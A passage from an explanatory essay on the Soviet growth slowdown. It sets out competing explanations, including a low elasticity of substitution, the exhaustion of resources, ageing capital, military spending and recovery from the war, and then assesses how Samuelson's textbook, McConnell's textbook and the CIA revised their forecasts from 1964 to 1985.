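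Allen tested the low elasticity by putting Weitzman's parameters into a simple growth model, along with actual population growth and investment rates. Simulated GDP per head grew fast, slowed when actual growth did, and was within 10 percent of the real figure in 1989. This is impressive because Weitzman's data ended in about 1970. But the simulation includes no efficiency gains, whereas Weitzman had estimated gains of 2 percent a year in industry, so the close match does not confirm his whole account.

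Allen himself does not believe the elasticity was low, mainly because of Japan. In 1950 Japan was poorer than the Soviet Union, with GDP per head of $1,873 against $2,834 in 1991 dollars. Both countries then raised their investment rates, which reached 38 percent in Japan and 35 percent in the Soviet Union by 1989. Japan by then had almost twice as much capital per head, and its GDP per head was $17,757 against $7,078. Japanese engineers evidently found productive uses for all that capital, so if Soviet engineers could not, the reason must be something other than the technology itself.

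### Easterly and Fischer's test, and a correction

The best-known test, Easterly and Fischer's *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), came after the Soviet Union collapsed. It first compared Soviet growth with that of other countries, controlling for each country's investment in capital and education. By that measure, Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world, and it worsened over time relative to other countries.

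They then asked whether extensive growth was to blame. From 1950 to 1987, Soviet capital grew faster than output, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points a year depending on the decade. The gap was 2.3 to 3.2 points in Japan and even larger in South Korea. The economist Paul Krugman had used this similarity in 1994 to predict trouble for East Asia. But because only the Soviet economy had stalled, extensive growth could not by itself explain the slowdown.

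Easterly and Fischer fitted a CES production function to CIA data, allowing the rate of TFP growth to differ by decade. They estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 0.37, and concluded that TFP had grown steadily at about 1.1 percent a year while the returns on new capital collapsed.

Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found a simple mistake in the equation used in this work. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, explains that the equation made the level of technology jump whenever a new decade began. Suppose efficiency grows 3 percent a year in the 1950s and ends the decade 34 percent above its starting level. If growth then slows to 1 percent, efficiency should keep rising from there, only more slowly. An equation with this kind of error instead applies the 1 percent rate to all the years since 1950, so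 efficiency suddenly drops to only 10 percent above its starting level.

Nothing like that appears in the data, so the equation could fit well only with nearly the same rate for every decade. The steady TFP growth was therefore largely a product of the equation, and with it held steady, only a low elasticity could account for the slowdown.

The table combines figures that Saul reports with some from Popov's *Life cycle of the centrally planned economy* (2006). All are average annual growth rates in percent.

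| | Output per worker | Capital per worker | TFP, elasticity 1 | TFP, Easterly and Fischer (elasticity 0.37) | TFP, Beare's correction (elasticity 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–59 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 1960–69 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 1970–79 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 1980–87 | 1.4 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

After the correction, TFP growth falls in every decade, much as Bergson had thought. The estimated elasticity doubles, but its margin of error is too large for the estimate to mean much. Simon's *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition* reports that Beare concluded that technological progress had slowed and that the data provided almost no information about the elasticity.

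Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, called the criticism "both valid and helpful". They let TFP growth change smoothly over time instead of by decade, and again found a low elasticity. But TFP growth also declined strongly, contradicting their earlier finding of steady efficiency growth. Their claim about the elasticity might still be right. Bairam (1990), in *Capital-Labour Substitution and Slowdown in Soviet Economic Growth*, had used a different function and also found an elasticity that was below 1 and falling. But when Saul kept the CIA's capital series and took output and labour from the Conference Board, the estimated elasticity rose from 0.37 to 0.69.

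In these figures TFP growth fell most between the 1950s and the 1960s, while in Ofer's it held up until 1970 and then stopped. A gradual decline from the 1950s makes it easier to blame institutions that had not changed, which weakens Allen's objection about timing.

### Exhausted mines, old factories and vacant jobs

Allen offers another explanation, which assumes neither a low elasticity nor lazy managers. In 1928 the Soviet Union had little capital and millions of underemployed peasants. New factories could always find workers, so output rose roughly in step with capital. In Allen's simulations, the policies that mattered most in the 1930s were reinvesting steel and machinery in heavy industry and giving factories credit to hire people whether or not it was profitable. Together they almost double the simulated 1939 capital stock, from 163 to 318 billion roubles. Forcing peasants into collective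 farms, which led to famine, adds only another 8 percent.

By about 1970 the Soviet Union had run out of spare workers. The share of first-shift jobs left unfilled rose from 1 percent in 1960 to 4.9 percent in 1970 and 12.2 percent in 1985. The country needed to close its worst plants and move their workers to better ones, but in Allen's view its leaders made two expensive mistakes instead.

One explanation is that planners invested heavily in old factories. During the 1960s and 1970s the Soviet Union built eight large steelworks on new sites, which supplied five-eighths of the growth in steel output between 1960 and 1980. Planners then shifted investment towards enlarging and re-equipping old mills, many of them small and short of space. Gosplan studies found that adding capacity at an old mill cost 55 percent more than building it on a new site. It did not save labour either, because planners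 had no reliable standard for how many workers a rebuilt plant needed. Plants in the Russian republic that received such investment in the early 1970s ended up with 18 percent more workers.

The other mistake was to pursue raw materials in Siberia at almost any cost. As the best deposits in the European part of the country ran down, miners had to dig deeper and move farther east. Between 1977 and 1982, the amount of rock they removed for each tonne of commercial iron ore rose from 5 to 8 tonnes. From 1975 to 1985, the coal industry's capital stock grew 62 percent and its workforce grew by a quarter, but it produced only 4 percent more coal. Over the same years, total factor productivity fell 24 percent in coal, 21 percent in oil and 12 percent in iron and steel, while it rose 8 percent in electricity, 12 percent in chemicals and 41 percent in gas.

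These differences between industries are Allen's best evidence. If the bonus system had been the main problem, it should have held back electricity and chemicals as much as coal. The differences also show how a low estimate of the elasticity could be misleading. Coal had become harder to reach, so capital rose by 62 percent while output rose by only 4 percent. An economist who saw only those two figures might conclude instead that machines cannot replace miners.

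Japan had almost no oil or iron ore and bought them wherever they were cheapest, while Soviet leaders wanted to be self-sufficient. The Soviet Union could also have used less energy, since in 1980 its economy used almost twice as much per dollar of GDP as rich countries did. But most factories, farms and homes had no meters, so officials could not tell who was wasting energy.

Popov also starts with the capital stock but blames planners for replacing too little of it. Building a new workshop adds more to output than replacing a machine in an old one, so planners under pressure to raise output kept building and left old equipment running. In the 1980s Soviet industry retired only 2 to 3 percent of its capital each year, compared with 4 to 5 percent in American manufacturing. The average age of machines rose from 8.3 years in 1970 to 10.3 in 1989. By the late 1980s Soviet machine-building plants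 had only 63 workers for every 100 machines.

Popov infers that a command economy has a life cycle. For roughly its first twenty years, almost all of its capital stock is new and productivity rises quickly. After about thirty years, much of that stock is wearing out, and new investment barely replaces what is lost. This would explain why Soviet productivity grew fastest in the 1950s, two decades after the great building drive of the 1930s. But the war had destroyed much of what that drive built, so the dates fit the explanation less well than they first appear to.

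Allen argues that too much was spent on old plants, while Popov argues that too little was replaced. Much of the apparent conflict probably comes from the Soviet category that Allen uses, which covers the expansion of existing plants as well as their re-equipment and reconstruction. A manager could spend "reconstruction" money on a new hall next to the old one and scrap nothing, which would fit both sets of figures.

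Both accounts leave central planning with some of the blame. A private mining company that had to sell at world prices would have abandoned many of the Siberian projects or gone bankrupt. Allen argues that Soviet managers carried out their plans, but the plans made no sense. He concludes that the power to redirect a whole economy by order was the system's strength early on and became its weakness once the orders were bad.

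### Military spending

Military spending probably had a small direct effect on the slowdown, although the arms race is a popular explanation for it. The CIA eventually estimated that defence took 12 percent of Soviet GDP in the late 1960s and 16 percent in the early 1980s. Allen calculates that investing the extra 4 percent instead would have raised the investment rate from 36 to 40 percent of GDP. Because returns on investment were already falling, this would not have added much growth. Ofer cites simulations with the leading econometric model of the Soviet economy, in which freezing defence spending, instead of letting it grow 4.5 percent a year, added 0.12 percentage points to annual growth.

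The timing of military spending does not fit the slowdown well either. The Soviet military was already expensive in the 1950s, when growth was fastest. Popov puts defence at 10 to 13 percent of output by the end of that decade, though Ofer thinks it may have been below 10. From the mid-1970s the government almost stopped increasing its weapons purchases, but economic growth kept falling. Easterly and Fischer did, however, find some evidence that the defence burden "modestly contributed" to the decline.

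The military more plausibly slowed growth by taking skilled people than by taking money. It took the best engineers and equipment, and the number of new civilian prototypes brought into use each year fell from the 1960s to 1985. When the Soviet Union built gas pipelines from Siberia, its most successful large compressor was a converted jet engine from the aviation ministry. Allen estimates that if the loss of researchers to the military caused the entire fall in TFP growth, it would account for more than half of the slowdown. That is an upper limit, and nobody has measured how much of the fall the loss of researchers actually caused.

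### Recovery from the war

In *Trends in Soviet Labour Productivity, 1928–1985* (1998), Harrison questions whether the slowdown before the 1970s needs a special explanation. He drew on the Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy, who argued that a country hit by war grows unusually fast until it returns to the path it would have followed in peacetime, not just to its prewar level of output. People mistake this fast growth for the normal rate and are then alarmed when it ends.

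Harrison fitted such a path to GNP per worker and estimated that the underlying growth rate was 2.1 percent a year from 1929 to 1973, and that the economy took about nine years to make up half of the ground it had lost. Recovery was therefore only half complete in 1954, although Dulles had considered reconstruction finished by 1950. On this estimate, the fading of the recovery explains all of the slowdown in the 1950s and 1960s. The underlying growth rate itself did not fall until 1973, when it dropped to 0.5 percent a year.

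Harrison acknowledges that the estimate of normal growth depends heavily on the three years from 1928 to 1930, because the 1930s and 1940s were so turbulent. The estimate also does not explain the break of 1973. But it leaves less for the other explanations to account for, and Allen's account of mines and vacant jobs fits a sudden break better than a gradual loss of efficiency does.

### Why the data fit several explanations

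Statistics alone cannot settle the argument between Bergson and Weitzman, because Soviet capital, labour and output all grew so smoothly. To separate the effect of capital from that of labour, an economist needs years in which one grew quickly and the other did not. Booms and slumps provide some such years in market economies. In *Production Functions Estimates for Soviet Industry and Some Implications*, Hocke, Kyn and Wagener (1976) found that the logarithms of Soviet industrial capital and labour had a correlation of 0.999 with each other and almost the same correlation with time. They attributed this largely to central planning, which kept growth steady.

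They showed the problem with an invented economy in which output grows 7.8 percent a year, capital 9 percent and labour 2 percent. A weight on capital of 0.2 fits these data perfectly, and so does a weight of 0.6. With 0.2, inputs account for 3.4 points of growth and TFP for 4.4. With 0.6, inputs account for 6.2 points and TFP for only 1.6.

They got equally contradictory results from real data, which were almost identical to Weitzman's. For Soviet industry from 1951 to 1970, they estimated technological progress at anything from slightly below zero to 6.5 percent a year, depending on the method. When they used totals for all industry, technological progress seemed to speed up from about −3 percent a year to 2 percent, but when they used ten separate branches, it seemed to slow down from between 4 and 6 percent to 2 percent. Most of their estimates of the elasticity were around 0.6, but the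 margins of error were too wide to rule out an elasticity of either zero or 1.

The capital figures may also be wrong. Nove, Khanin and others argued that the official investment series included hidden inflation, so the capital stock grew more slowly than reported. If capital grew 4.3 percent a year in the early 1980s rather than 6.3 percent, TFP growth on Bergson's weights rises from −0.5 percent to about 0.2 percent. Bergson and most other Western specialists thought the capital series was fairly sound, and Ofer considered the question open.

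By 1983 Weitzman himself saw no way to choose between the two versions "on statistical grounds alone". The versions also overlap, because poor innovation can show up in the data as a low elasticity. If Soviet engineers had been better at designing machines that saved labour, factories could have replaced workers with capital more easily, and the measured elasticity would have been higher.

### What each explanation implied for a forecaster

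Explanations that fit the past equally well can still lead to very different forecasts. Under a Cobb-Douglas function with a constant investment share, growth eventually settles at

growth of labour + TFP growth ÷ (1 − weight on capital).

In the invented economy of Hocke and colleagues, this gives long-run growth of 7.5 percent a year if the weight on capital is 0.2, 6.0 percent if it is 0.6, and only 3 percent if it is 0.8. For real Soviet industry, they calculated that output per worker would grow 3.2 to 4.7 percent a year in the long run, depending on the weight.

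The same formula can be applied to the whole economy in the early 1980s, when labour was growing 0.7 percent a year. With a capital weight of one-third and Ofer's TFP growth of −0.5 percent, long-run growth is about zero. If reforms had brought TFP growth back to its 1960s rate of 1.5 percent, long-run growth would have been about 3 percent. Under Easterly and Fischer's original estimates, capital's contribution fades and growth settles near the sum of labour and TFP growth, 0.7 + 1.1 = 1.8 percent. A forecaster who believed Bergson's figures therefore had reason to expect either stagnation or a real recovery, depending on whether reforms revived TFP growth, while one who believed in a low elasticity of substitution and steady TFP growth would have expected growth to stay near 2 percent.

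The explanations also differ on how much growth extra investment could add. If the capital weight is one-third, raising the growth of capital by one percentage point adds a third of a point to output growth. In the example with an elasticity of 0.4, the same increase adds about a tenth of a point once capital per worker has quadrupled. Weitzman thought that by the 1980s only faster technological change could revive growth, whichever explanation was right.

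Allen's account leaves more room for recovery, because a government could have closed bad mines and imported ore without improving Soviet research. Popov's account leaves less, because he thought planners could not stop building new plants without making shortages worse. A forecaster in 1955 who had Harrison's estimates would have expected growth in output per worker to slow gradually towards about 2 percent a year whatever the planners did, but would have had no warning of the break in 1973.

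## How forecasters revised their predictions, 1964 to 1985

By 1966 anyone who followed the Soviet economy would have known that it had slowed. Rush Greenslade, the CIA's leading expert on it, called the slowdown "a well-known story", and Abram Bergson called it a "very familiar fact". Trachtenberg points out that even someone who only glanced at the headlines in the *New York Times* would have known. Faced with the same news, the best-selling textbook authors mostly kept their forecast and changed its dates, while the CIA's economists kept lowering theirs, though usually by too little.

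### Samuelson's later editions

In 1961 Paul Samuelson's chart showed Soviet GNP passing American GNP in 1984 at the earliest. The table shows his forecasts in later editions of *Economics*. Levy and Peart read the first three pairs of dates off his charts, and the last pair comes from Marginal Revolution. As in 1961, the earlier date in each of Levy and Peart's pairs assumes slow American growth and the later date assumes fast growth.

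| Edition | Overtaking year | Years away at publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1984 to 1997 | 23 to 36 |
| 1967 | 1977 to 1995 | 10 to 28 |
| 1970 | 1988 to 2005 | 18 to 35 |
| 1980 | 2002 to 2012 | 22 to 32 |

Nineteen years passed between the first edition in the table and the last, and the earliest overtaking year moved eighteen years further off.

The overtaking dates in the 1967 edition are the oddest, because they moved closer after several years of slow Soviet growth. The chart still began in 1960. If it still put Soviet GNP at half the American level that year, overtaking by 1977 required the Soviet economy to grow 4.1 percentage points a year faster than the American one, compared with 2.9 points for the earliest date in the 1961 edition. The later date required a lead of about 2 points in both editions. The earlier and later dates both assume the fastest Soviet growth, so the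 larger lead required for the earlier date must have come mostly from a lower minimum for American growth. Yet Samuelson wrote in a note beside the chart that American growth since 1960 had been at the very top of his range.

In the same note, Samuelson wrote that Soviet growth may have been at the bottom of its range "because of bad weather and crops" and a shorter working week. He gave the same reasons in 1970. But a bad harvest lowers output only until the next normal one, so weather cannot hold down growth for a decade unless it keeps getting worse. CIA analysts dated the cut in the working week to 1956 to 1959, before the chart began. By 1977 they also thought the harsh weather of the 1960s was probably closer to normal than the milder weather that followed. If so, Samuelson was treating ordinary weather as bad luck.

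As late as 1989, students read in the textbook that the Soviet economy was proof that "a socialist command economy can function and even thrive". The economist Bryan Caplan, who had used that edition as a student, quotes the line in Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?* "Function" was defensible, since the Soviet Union had industrialized and was still producing, but "thrive" was much harder to defend. The CIA had already estimated in *USSR: Trends in Gross National Product* (1987) that growth had averaged only a little above 2 percent a year since 1975.

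### McConnell's unchanged ratio

In 1963 Campbell McConnell, who wrote another best-selling textbook, put Soviet GNP at half of American GNP and said it was growing "two to three times" as fast, according to Marginal Revolution. He continued to report faster Soviet growth through at least ten editions, but the 1990 edition still put Soviet GNP at half of American GNP. Students could have caught the mistake with simple arithmetic, because faster growth would have raised that share.

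Suppose the American economy grew 3 percent a year and the Soviet economy grew twice as fast, at 6 percent. Starting from half in 1963, the ratio in 1990 would be

0.5 × (1.06 ÷ 1.03)^27 = 1.09.

The Soviet economy could have stayed at half the size of the American one only if both had grown at the same rate. If it had grown one percentage point a year faster, it would have reached 65 percent of the American economy's size by 1990. If it had grown twice as fast as the American economy, it would have overtaken it in about 1987. If it had grown three times as fast, it would have done so in about 1975 and been more than twice as large by 1990.

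McConnell could have reconciled the numbers by lowering his estimate of the Soviet economy's size in 1963. If it grew 6 percent a year and reached half the American level in 1990, it must have started at about 23 percent of the American level in 1963. Economists do revise such estimates for good reasons, such as better price comparisons. The CIA described Soviet GNP as roughly half of American GNP in 1977, and later put the figure for 1975 at 58 percent. But such a revision changes the forecast as well as the historical estimate, so readers need to know about it.

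McConnell's claim about size was closer to the CIA's estimates than his other claim. The CIA's *USSR Monthly Review* put Soviet output at 49 percent of American output in 1960. The rise to 58 percent by 1975 implies that the Soviet economy grew 1.1 percentage points a year faster than the American economy over those fifteen years, and no faster afterward.

### Why the textbooks changed so little

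In 2006, before they had studied the textbooks systematically, Levy and Peart suggested that economists who cared about their discipline would look for excuses for failed forecasts, such as the weather. They reasoned that economists had only one model of central planning, so a failed forecast would look like a failure of economics itself.

They expressed the idea as a formula for what an expert wants from an estimate:

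U = (B^a × E^b)^(1−σ) × (B^c × E^d)^σ

Here E is the accuracy of the estimate and B is its bias in the direction the client would like. The exponents *a* and *b* describe what the expert cares about, *c* and *d* describe what the client cares about, and σ is how much the expert cares about pleasing the client. An expert who wants only the truth has *a* = 0, but bias still enters the formula with an exponent of *c* × σ, so an honest expert with any sympathy for the client will accept some loss of accuracy. Levy and Peart argued that a textbook author's client is the economics profession, because teachers choose the books that students buy.

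They published this prediction in advance and said they would test it on every introductory economics textbook in the Library of Congress catalogue. The later study, *Soviet growth and American textbooks* (Levy and Peart, 2011), was much narrower and mainly compared five textbook authors, sorted by politics and by how much attention they paid to institutions. Levy and Peart classed Samuelson, Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner as liberal, and McConnell and George Bach as politically neutral. They found that textbooks published between 1960 and 1980 overestimated Soviet growth, played down the uncertainty and kept the ratio of Soviet to American output constant.

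Samuelson and McConnell made the worst overestimates. Only one of them was among the three liberals, so politics doesn't seem to explain the errors. Both relied on the production possibilities frontier, a curve that shows the most an economy can make of one good for each amount of another. Samuelson wrote in 1948 that the Russians had already been on their curve before the war because they had no unemployment. If two economies are on their curves, neither wastes anything, so the one that invests more should grow faster. Tarshis and Heilbroner were further to the left than Samuelson, but they described Soviet institutions in more detail and were more tentative about where the economy was going.

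This finding fits only part of the 2006 hypothesis. Tarshis and Heilbroner belonged to the same profession as Samuelson and McConnell and wrote for the same teachers, so loyalty to economics alone cannot explain why Samuelson and McConnell did worse. A habit of assuming efficiency explains it better. The comparison also covers only five authors and depends on someone's judgment of which were "liberal" and which wrote richly enough about institutions.

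Caplan thinks the real cause was left-wing bias, and that Samuelson and other mainstream Keynesians were "socialists at heart". He objects that Levy and Peart's sample contains no committed right-wingers, and he would bet that ideology would predict economists' views of the Soviet Union far better in a larger sample. He may be right about that, but nobody has tested it. Bias poorly explains the original 1961 forecast, since Allen Dulles, Eisenhower's CIA director, had also been warning that the Soviet Union was catching up. It more plausibly explains why Samuelson kept the forecast after the CIA had become much gloomier about Soviet growth, though reluctance to admit a mistake would explain that too.

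Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, defended the textbook authors using Robert Solow's 1956 growth model. Caplan quotes and answers this defence in Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism*. DeLong starts from a Cobb-Douglas production function and assumes that Soviet efficiency would remain a roughly constant fraction of the higher American level. He argues that a totalitarian state can hold down consumption and build up much more capital, which eventually outweighs its lower efficiency.

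Caplan replies that he has seen little evidence that Samuelson reasoned this way in the 1960s. He also argues that an unbiased economist would have expected efficiency to grow faster under capitalism, and would have counted much Soviet "investment" as waste.

DeLong's reasoning is valid, but whether it leads to overtaking depends on the numbers. In the Solow model, long-run output per worker is proportional to

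A^(1/(1−α)) × s^(α/(1−α)),

where *A* is efficiency, α is the weight on capital and *s* is the share of output invested. For 1975, the CIA put that share at nearly 30 percent in the Soviet Union and 16 percent in the United States, and it put the Soviet labour force at one and a half times the American. With a capital weight of one-third, and the same depreciation and long-run growth rates in both countries, the higher investment share raises Soviet output per worker by 37 percent. Soviet GNP would then overtake American GNP only if Soviet efficiency were above 62 percent of the American level. If it were 50 percent, Soviet GNP would level off at 73 percent of American GNP and stay there.

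An economist using this model in 1961 could therefore reasonably have expected the Soviet Union either to overtake the United States or not to. The assumption that Soviet efficiency would keep pace became hard to defend once specialists began measuring it.

### How the CIA changed its explanation

The CIA's economists also explained the slowdown away at first. When they announced it in January 1964, they blamed much of it on defence spending, which they said had risen by about a third between 1959 and 1963. This explanation comforted anyone who expected fast growth to return, because a government can reverse a defence build-up.

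By 1970 forecasters had stopped blaming defence spending for slower growth. One analyst found that defence had taken about 13 percent of GNP in the mid-1950s, when growth was fast, and about 9 percent in the 1960s, when it was slower. The analyst called the defence explanation a "bugaboo". The CIA later raised its estimates of defence's share for every period, but that share was still highest in the 1950s. Investment had not suffered either, rising from about 23 percent of GNP in the late 1950s to about 27 percent in 1969.

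Economists had meanwhile found a better explanation for the slowdown: slower growth in total factor productivity. A CIA study of November 1964, which Noren describes, found that productivity growth in industry had fallen from nearly 5 percent a year between 1954 and 1960 to about 2 percent between 1961 and 1963. The analysts thought part of the decline was a trend "likely to persist over the near future". In 1967 the CIA estimated that productivity growth in the whole economy had fallen from 2.8 percent a year in the late 1950s to 0.6 percent in the early 1960s, enough to explain most of the slowdown.

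Bergson also became less optimistic. In 1961 he had been cautiously optimistic about Soviet growth because the state could decide how much the country invested. He later saw that sustaining growth this way would require investing an ever larger share of output, a difficulty he called "the very heart of the Russian problem". In a 1973 article he concluded that the traditional Soviet model might not long outlive Stalin.

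### The projections of 1977 to 1984

In 1977 the CIA published its most important forecast of the decade in *Soviet Economic Problems and Prospects*, a report from Congress's Joint Economic Committee. The agency's economists concluded that a "marked reduction" in growth in the 1980s seemed almost inevitable. Low birth rates in the 1960s meant that the labour force would soon grow less than 1 percent a year, and the easily reached fuel and minerals west of the Urals were running out. The economists gave a best case and a worse one, which assumed that Soviet leaders would fail to act quickly on energy.

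Two years later they tried a much larger model in the CIA's *Simulations of Soviet Growth Options to 1985* (1979). Its baseline assumed that Soviet leaders would keep dividing workers and investment among industries as they had in 1977. The economists then changed one policy at a time and found that none of the usual changes could prevent growth from falling. The CIA's *USSR: Economic Projections, 1982-90* (1982) and a paper of February 1984 extended the projections to the end of the decade.

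The table gives average annual GNP growth in percent. The outcomes are Ofer's figures for 1975–80 and 1980–85.

| Projection | Late 1970s | 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| 1977, best case | about 4 | 3 to 3.5 until the mid-1980s |
| 1977, without prompt action on energy | about 3.5 | 2 to 2.5 |
| 1979, baseline | 3.6 | 2.5 (1981–85) |
| 1982, baseline | | below 2 |
| 1984, baseline | | about 2 |
| Outcome | 2.6 | 2.0 (1980–85) |

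The CIA's economists got the direction right each time, but until 1982 their numbers were generally too high. Their forecasts for the late 1970s were little better than simply extending the 3.7 percent growth of 1970 to 1975. The 1979 baseline was a full percentage point too high for 1976 to 1980, even though the research ended in December 1978, when more than half of that period was over. Their forecasts for the early 1980s were much better than simple extension, which would have been 1.7 points too high.

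The CIA's forecasters also warned readers not to treat some of these numbers as predictions. They called the 1979 baseline "a point of departure, not an estimate", and said in 1982 that their projection was not a formal "best estimate". These cautions were fair, but they make it harder to say when the CIA was wrong. The 1982 projection is even harder to judge because the forecasters also said they had chosen assumptions to represent the most likely developments.

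The outcomes in the table also depend on the CIA's own estimates. Western economists relied heavily on the agency for estimates of Soviet GNP, so people largely judged its forecasts against its own figures. Noren calls the projections "remarkably accurate", but specifies that he is comparing them with the CIA's estimates of growth. If Khanin's estimate of less than 1 percent a year for the early 1980s is right, even the gloomy projections of 1982 and 1984 were probably too high.

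Soviet growth reached about 3 percent in 1983, and that one good year raised hopes again. The title of an American intelligence memorandum from October 1984 was a question about whether the Soviet economy was "on the road to recovery". According to the memorandum, growth in 1983 was between half a point and one point above the average in earlier projections for the 1980s.

Even the CIA's projections, which were too high, made Samuelson's dates unlikely. If Soviet GNP was 55 percent of American GNP in 1980, it had to grow about 2.7 percentage points a year faster than American GNP to overtake it by 2002, and about 1.9 points faster to overtake it by 2012. The CIA's public baseline had Soviet growth at 2.5 percent a year in the early 1980s. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have overtaken the United States by 2002 only if the American economy shrank slightly every year, and by 2012 only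 if it grew no more than 0.6 percent a year.

### The oil forecast of 1977

The CIA was far too gloomy about oil. In 1976 its analysts expected the Soviet Union to produce 590 million tonnes in 1980. Nine months later, in March 1977, they predicted that production would peak by the early 1980s at the latest, at 550 to 600 million tonnes a year, and then fall sharply. They expected it to drop to 400 to 500 million tonnes by 1985, and thought the Soviet Union might have to start importing oil.

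Soviet oil production reached 603 million tonnes in 1980 and 616 million in 1983. It fell to 595 million in 1985, still 19 percent above the top of the CIA's forecast range, and then recovered to 624 million in 1987 and 1988.

The analysts were right that water was flooding the existing wells and that the industry was not finding new fields fast enough to replace the oil it pumped. But they underestimated both the reserves and how readily Soviet leaders would move money and equipment to Siberia in the middle of a five-year plan, something a command economy did well. But the oil industry's productivity fell, and other industries lost investment.

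The oil forecast also lowered the growth forecasts. In the 1979 baseline, a shortage left the economy with only 93 percent of the oil it needed in 1983 and 87 percent in 1984, which reduced average growth to 2.5 percent. No shortage on that scale occurred, yet growth was still below 2.5 percent. The CIA's economists had therefore been too optimistic about the rest of the economy, and their mistake about oil hid part of that error. The 1977 study has a similar problem. Its lower range of 2 to 2.5 percent, which looks accurate, applied only if Soviet leaders neglected energy. They didn't, so the fairer comparison is arguably with the study's best case, which was at least a percentage point too high.

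The CIA also misjudged Soviet military spending for years. Until 1982 its analysts said this spending was growing 4 to 5 percent a year, but they later estimated that weapons purchases had been flat since the mid-1970s. Like textbook authors, the analysts had clients who preferred some answers to others, and senior officials at the CIA and the Defense Department resisted the new figures because they came out during President Reagan's military build-up.

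### Kontorovich and Trachtenberg on the specialists

Historians and economists still disagree about how well specialists predicted Soviet growth. Kontorovich (2001), in *Economists, Soviet Growth Slowdown and the Collapse*, argues that they persistently predicted too much growth and failed to foresee that it would virtually end between the late 1970s and the early 1980s. Trachtenberg replies that by the late 1960s the specialists understood why growth was slowing and why it would probably keep slowing.

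Trachtenberg has good evidence for this. In 1962 Gregory Grossman, an economist at Berkeley, argued that running an economy by command was increasingly at odds with the complexity of modern production. In 1966 Greenslade wrote that no commands could cure the Soviet Union's economic troubles, because the causes of the slowdown were rooted as deeply in the system as the Party's justification for ruling. Three other analysts gave a fair description of what later happened under Gorbachev when they wrote that year that even modest reforms might carry Soviet leaders further than they intended, and that the result might be "a second economic revolution".

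Some later warnings did not depend on GNP estimates. The demographers Christopher Davis and Murray Feshbach found that Soviet infant mortality had risen by more than half in the 1970s. Men's life expectancy fell from 67 years in 1964 to about 62 in 1982. The CIA paid little attention to such figures, but the *Washington Post* put them on its front page in 1980.

Trachtenberg is less convincing on how accurate the specialists were overall, because he mainly collects those who saw trouble coming. He acknowledges that some experts were still fairly optimistic in 1983. The warnings from the 1960s also seldom gave a growth rate or a date, so they are hard to score. An economist who wrote of a Soviet "crisis" in 1966 could have claimed to be right in 1970, 1980 or 1990.

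Kontorovich is right about the numbers, and Trachtenberg is right that the specialists had a sound explanation. Most of what they say is compatible, because a forecaster can explain correctly why growth is falling and still underestimate how fast it will fall. The CIA's economists did this in 1977. They expected growth to be lower in the 1980s than in the early 1970s, for reasons that largely held up, but their best case was still too high.

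Trachtenberg quotes Kontorovich as writing that Western specialists failed to recognize "observable tendencies", including the continued decline of growth rates. But CIA economists repeatedly recognized the decline in their published work, and so did Bergson. Kontorovich also claims that the specialists missed the virtual end of growth, and whether he is right depends on whose figures are correct. If the economy was still growing 2 percent a year in the early 1980s, as the CIA estimated, growth had not ended and the last forecasts were good. If Khanin was right, the economy had nearly stopped growing and the specialists did not notice at the time.

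## The dispute over the true size of the Soviet economy since 1985

Until the mid-1980s, Western specialists argued mainly about how fast the Soviet economy was growing. After Gorbachev came to power in 1985, censorship eased and Soviet economists began to publish their own doubts about the official figures. By 1990 Soviet shops were visibly short of goods, and American politicians wanted to know how large the economy had ever been. Earlier forecasts of when it would overtake the American economy also depended on its size.

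### Khanin and Selyunin's estimates

In February 1987 the Moscow literary magazine *Novy Mir* published "Lukavaya tsifra" ("The Sly Figure"), an article by Grigorii Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin. According to the government, Soviet national income had grown about ninetyfold between 1928 and 1985, but Khanin and Selyunin estimated that it had grown six- to sevenfold.

Khanin distrusted totals in roubles because of hidden inflation. He preferred quantities that managers had less reason or opportunity to inflate, such as physical output and the use of electricity and materials. Suppose an industry reports that its output has doubled, but it has used only 50 percent more electricity. Unless it now uses power much more efficiently, its output probably rose by closer to 50 percent. Any single estimate like this is crude, so Khanin made several and averaged them.

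The article caused a sensation in Moscow, but it contradicted the Soviet government far more than it contradicted Western economists. Harrison uses a series by the economic historian Angus Maddison in which Soviet GDP per head grew by a factor of 4.8 between 1929 and 1985. Because the population also grew, total output rose about eightfold.

The table shows average annual growth in percent, using figures Harrison collected. The official figures and Khanin's measure net material product, while the CIA's figures, from 1990, measure GNP.

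| Period | Official | Khanin | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| 1960–65 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 1965–70 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 1970–75 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1975–80 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 1980–85 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 1985–87 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

According to official figures, Soviet output in 1987 was 10.8 times its 1950 level, which implies growth of 6.6 percent a year, not the 5.2 percent in Harrison's text. Khanin and the CIA both estimated that output rose about fourfold.

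Khanin estimates that the Soviet economy grew 7.2 percent a year in the 1950s, two percentage points more than the CIA's estimate of 5.2 percent. His figures therefore make the early optimists look better informed and the later slowdown look much worse. Allen Dulles's testimony implied that the Soviet economy would overtake the American economy in about 1982. Khanin's rate would hardly change that date, while the CIA's would move it to about 2006.

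Harrison prefers the CIA's series, mainly because other economists can check how Bergson, and later the agency's analysts, calculated their estimates. That is a good reason to use it, though a transparent estimate can still be wrong.

### The CIA's revisions of past growth

The CIA also kept revising its estimates of past growth. In 1967 it estimated that Soviet GNP had grown 6.8 percent a year from 1951 to 1955. It lowered the figure to 5.5 percent in 1982 and to 4.9 percent in 1990, according to figures that Trachtenberg collects in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*. Over five years, output grows 39 percent at the first rate and 27 percent at the last.

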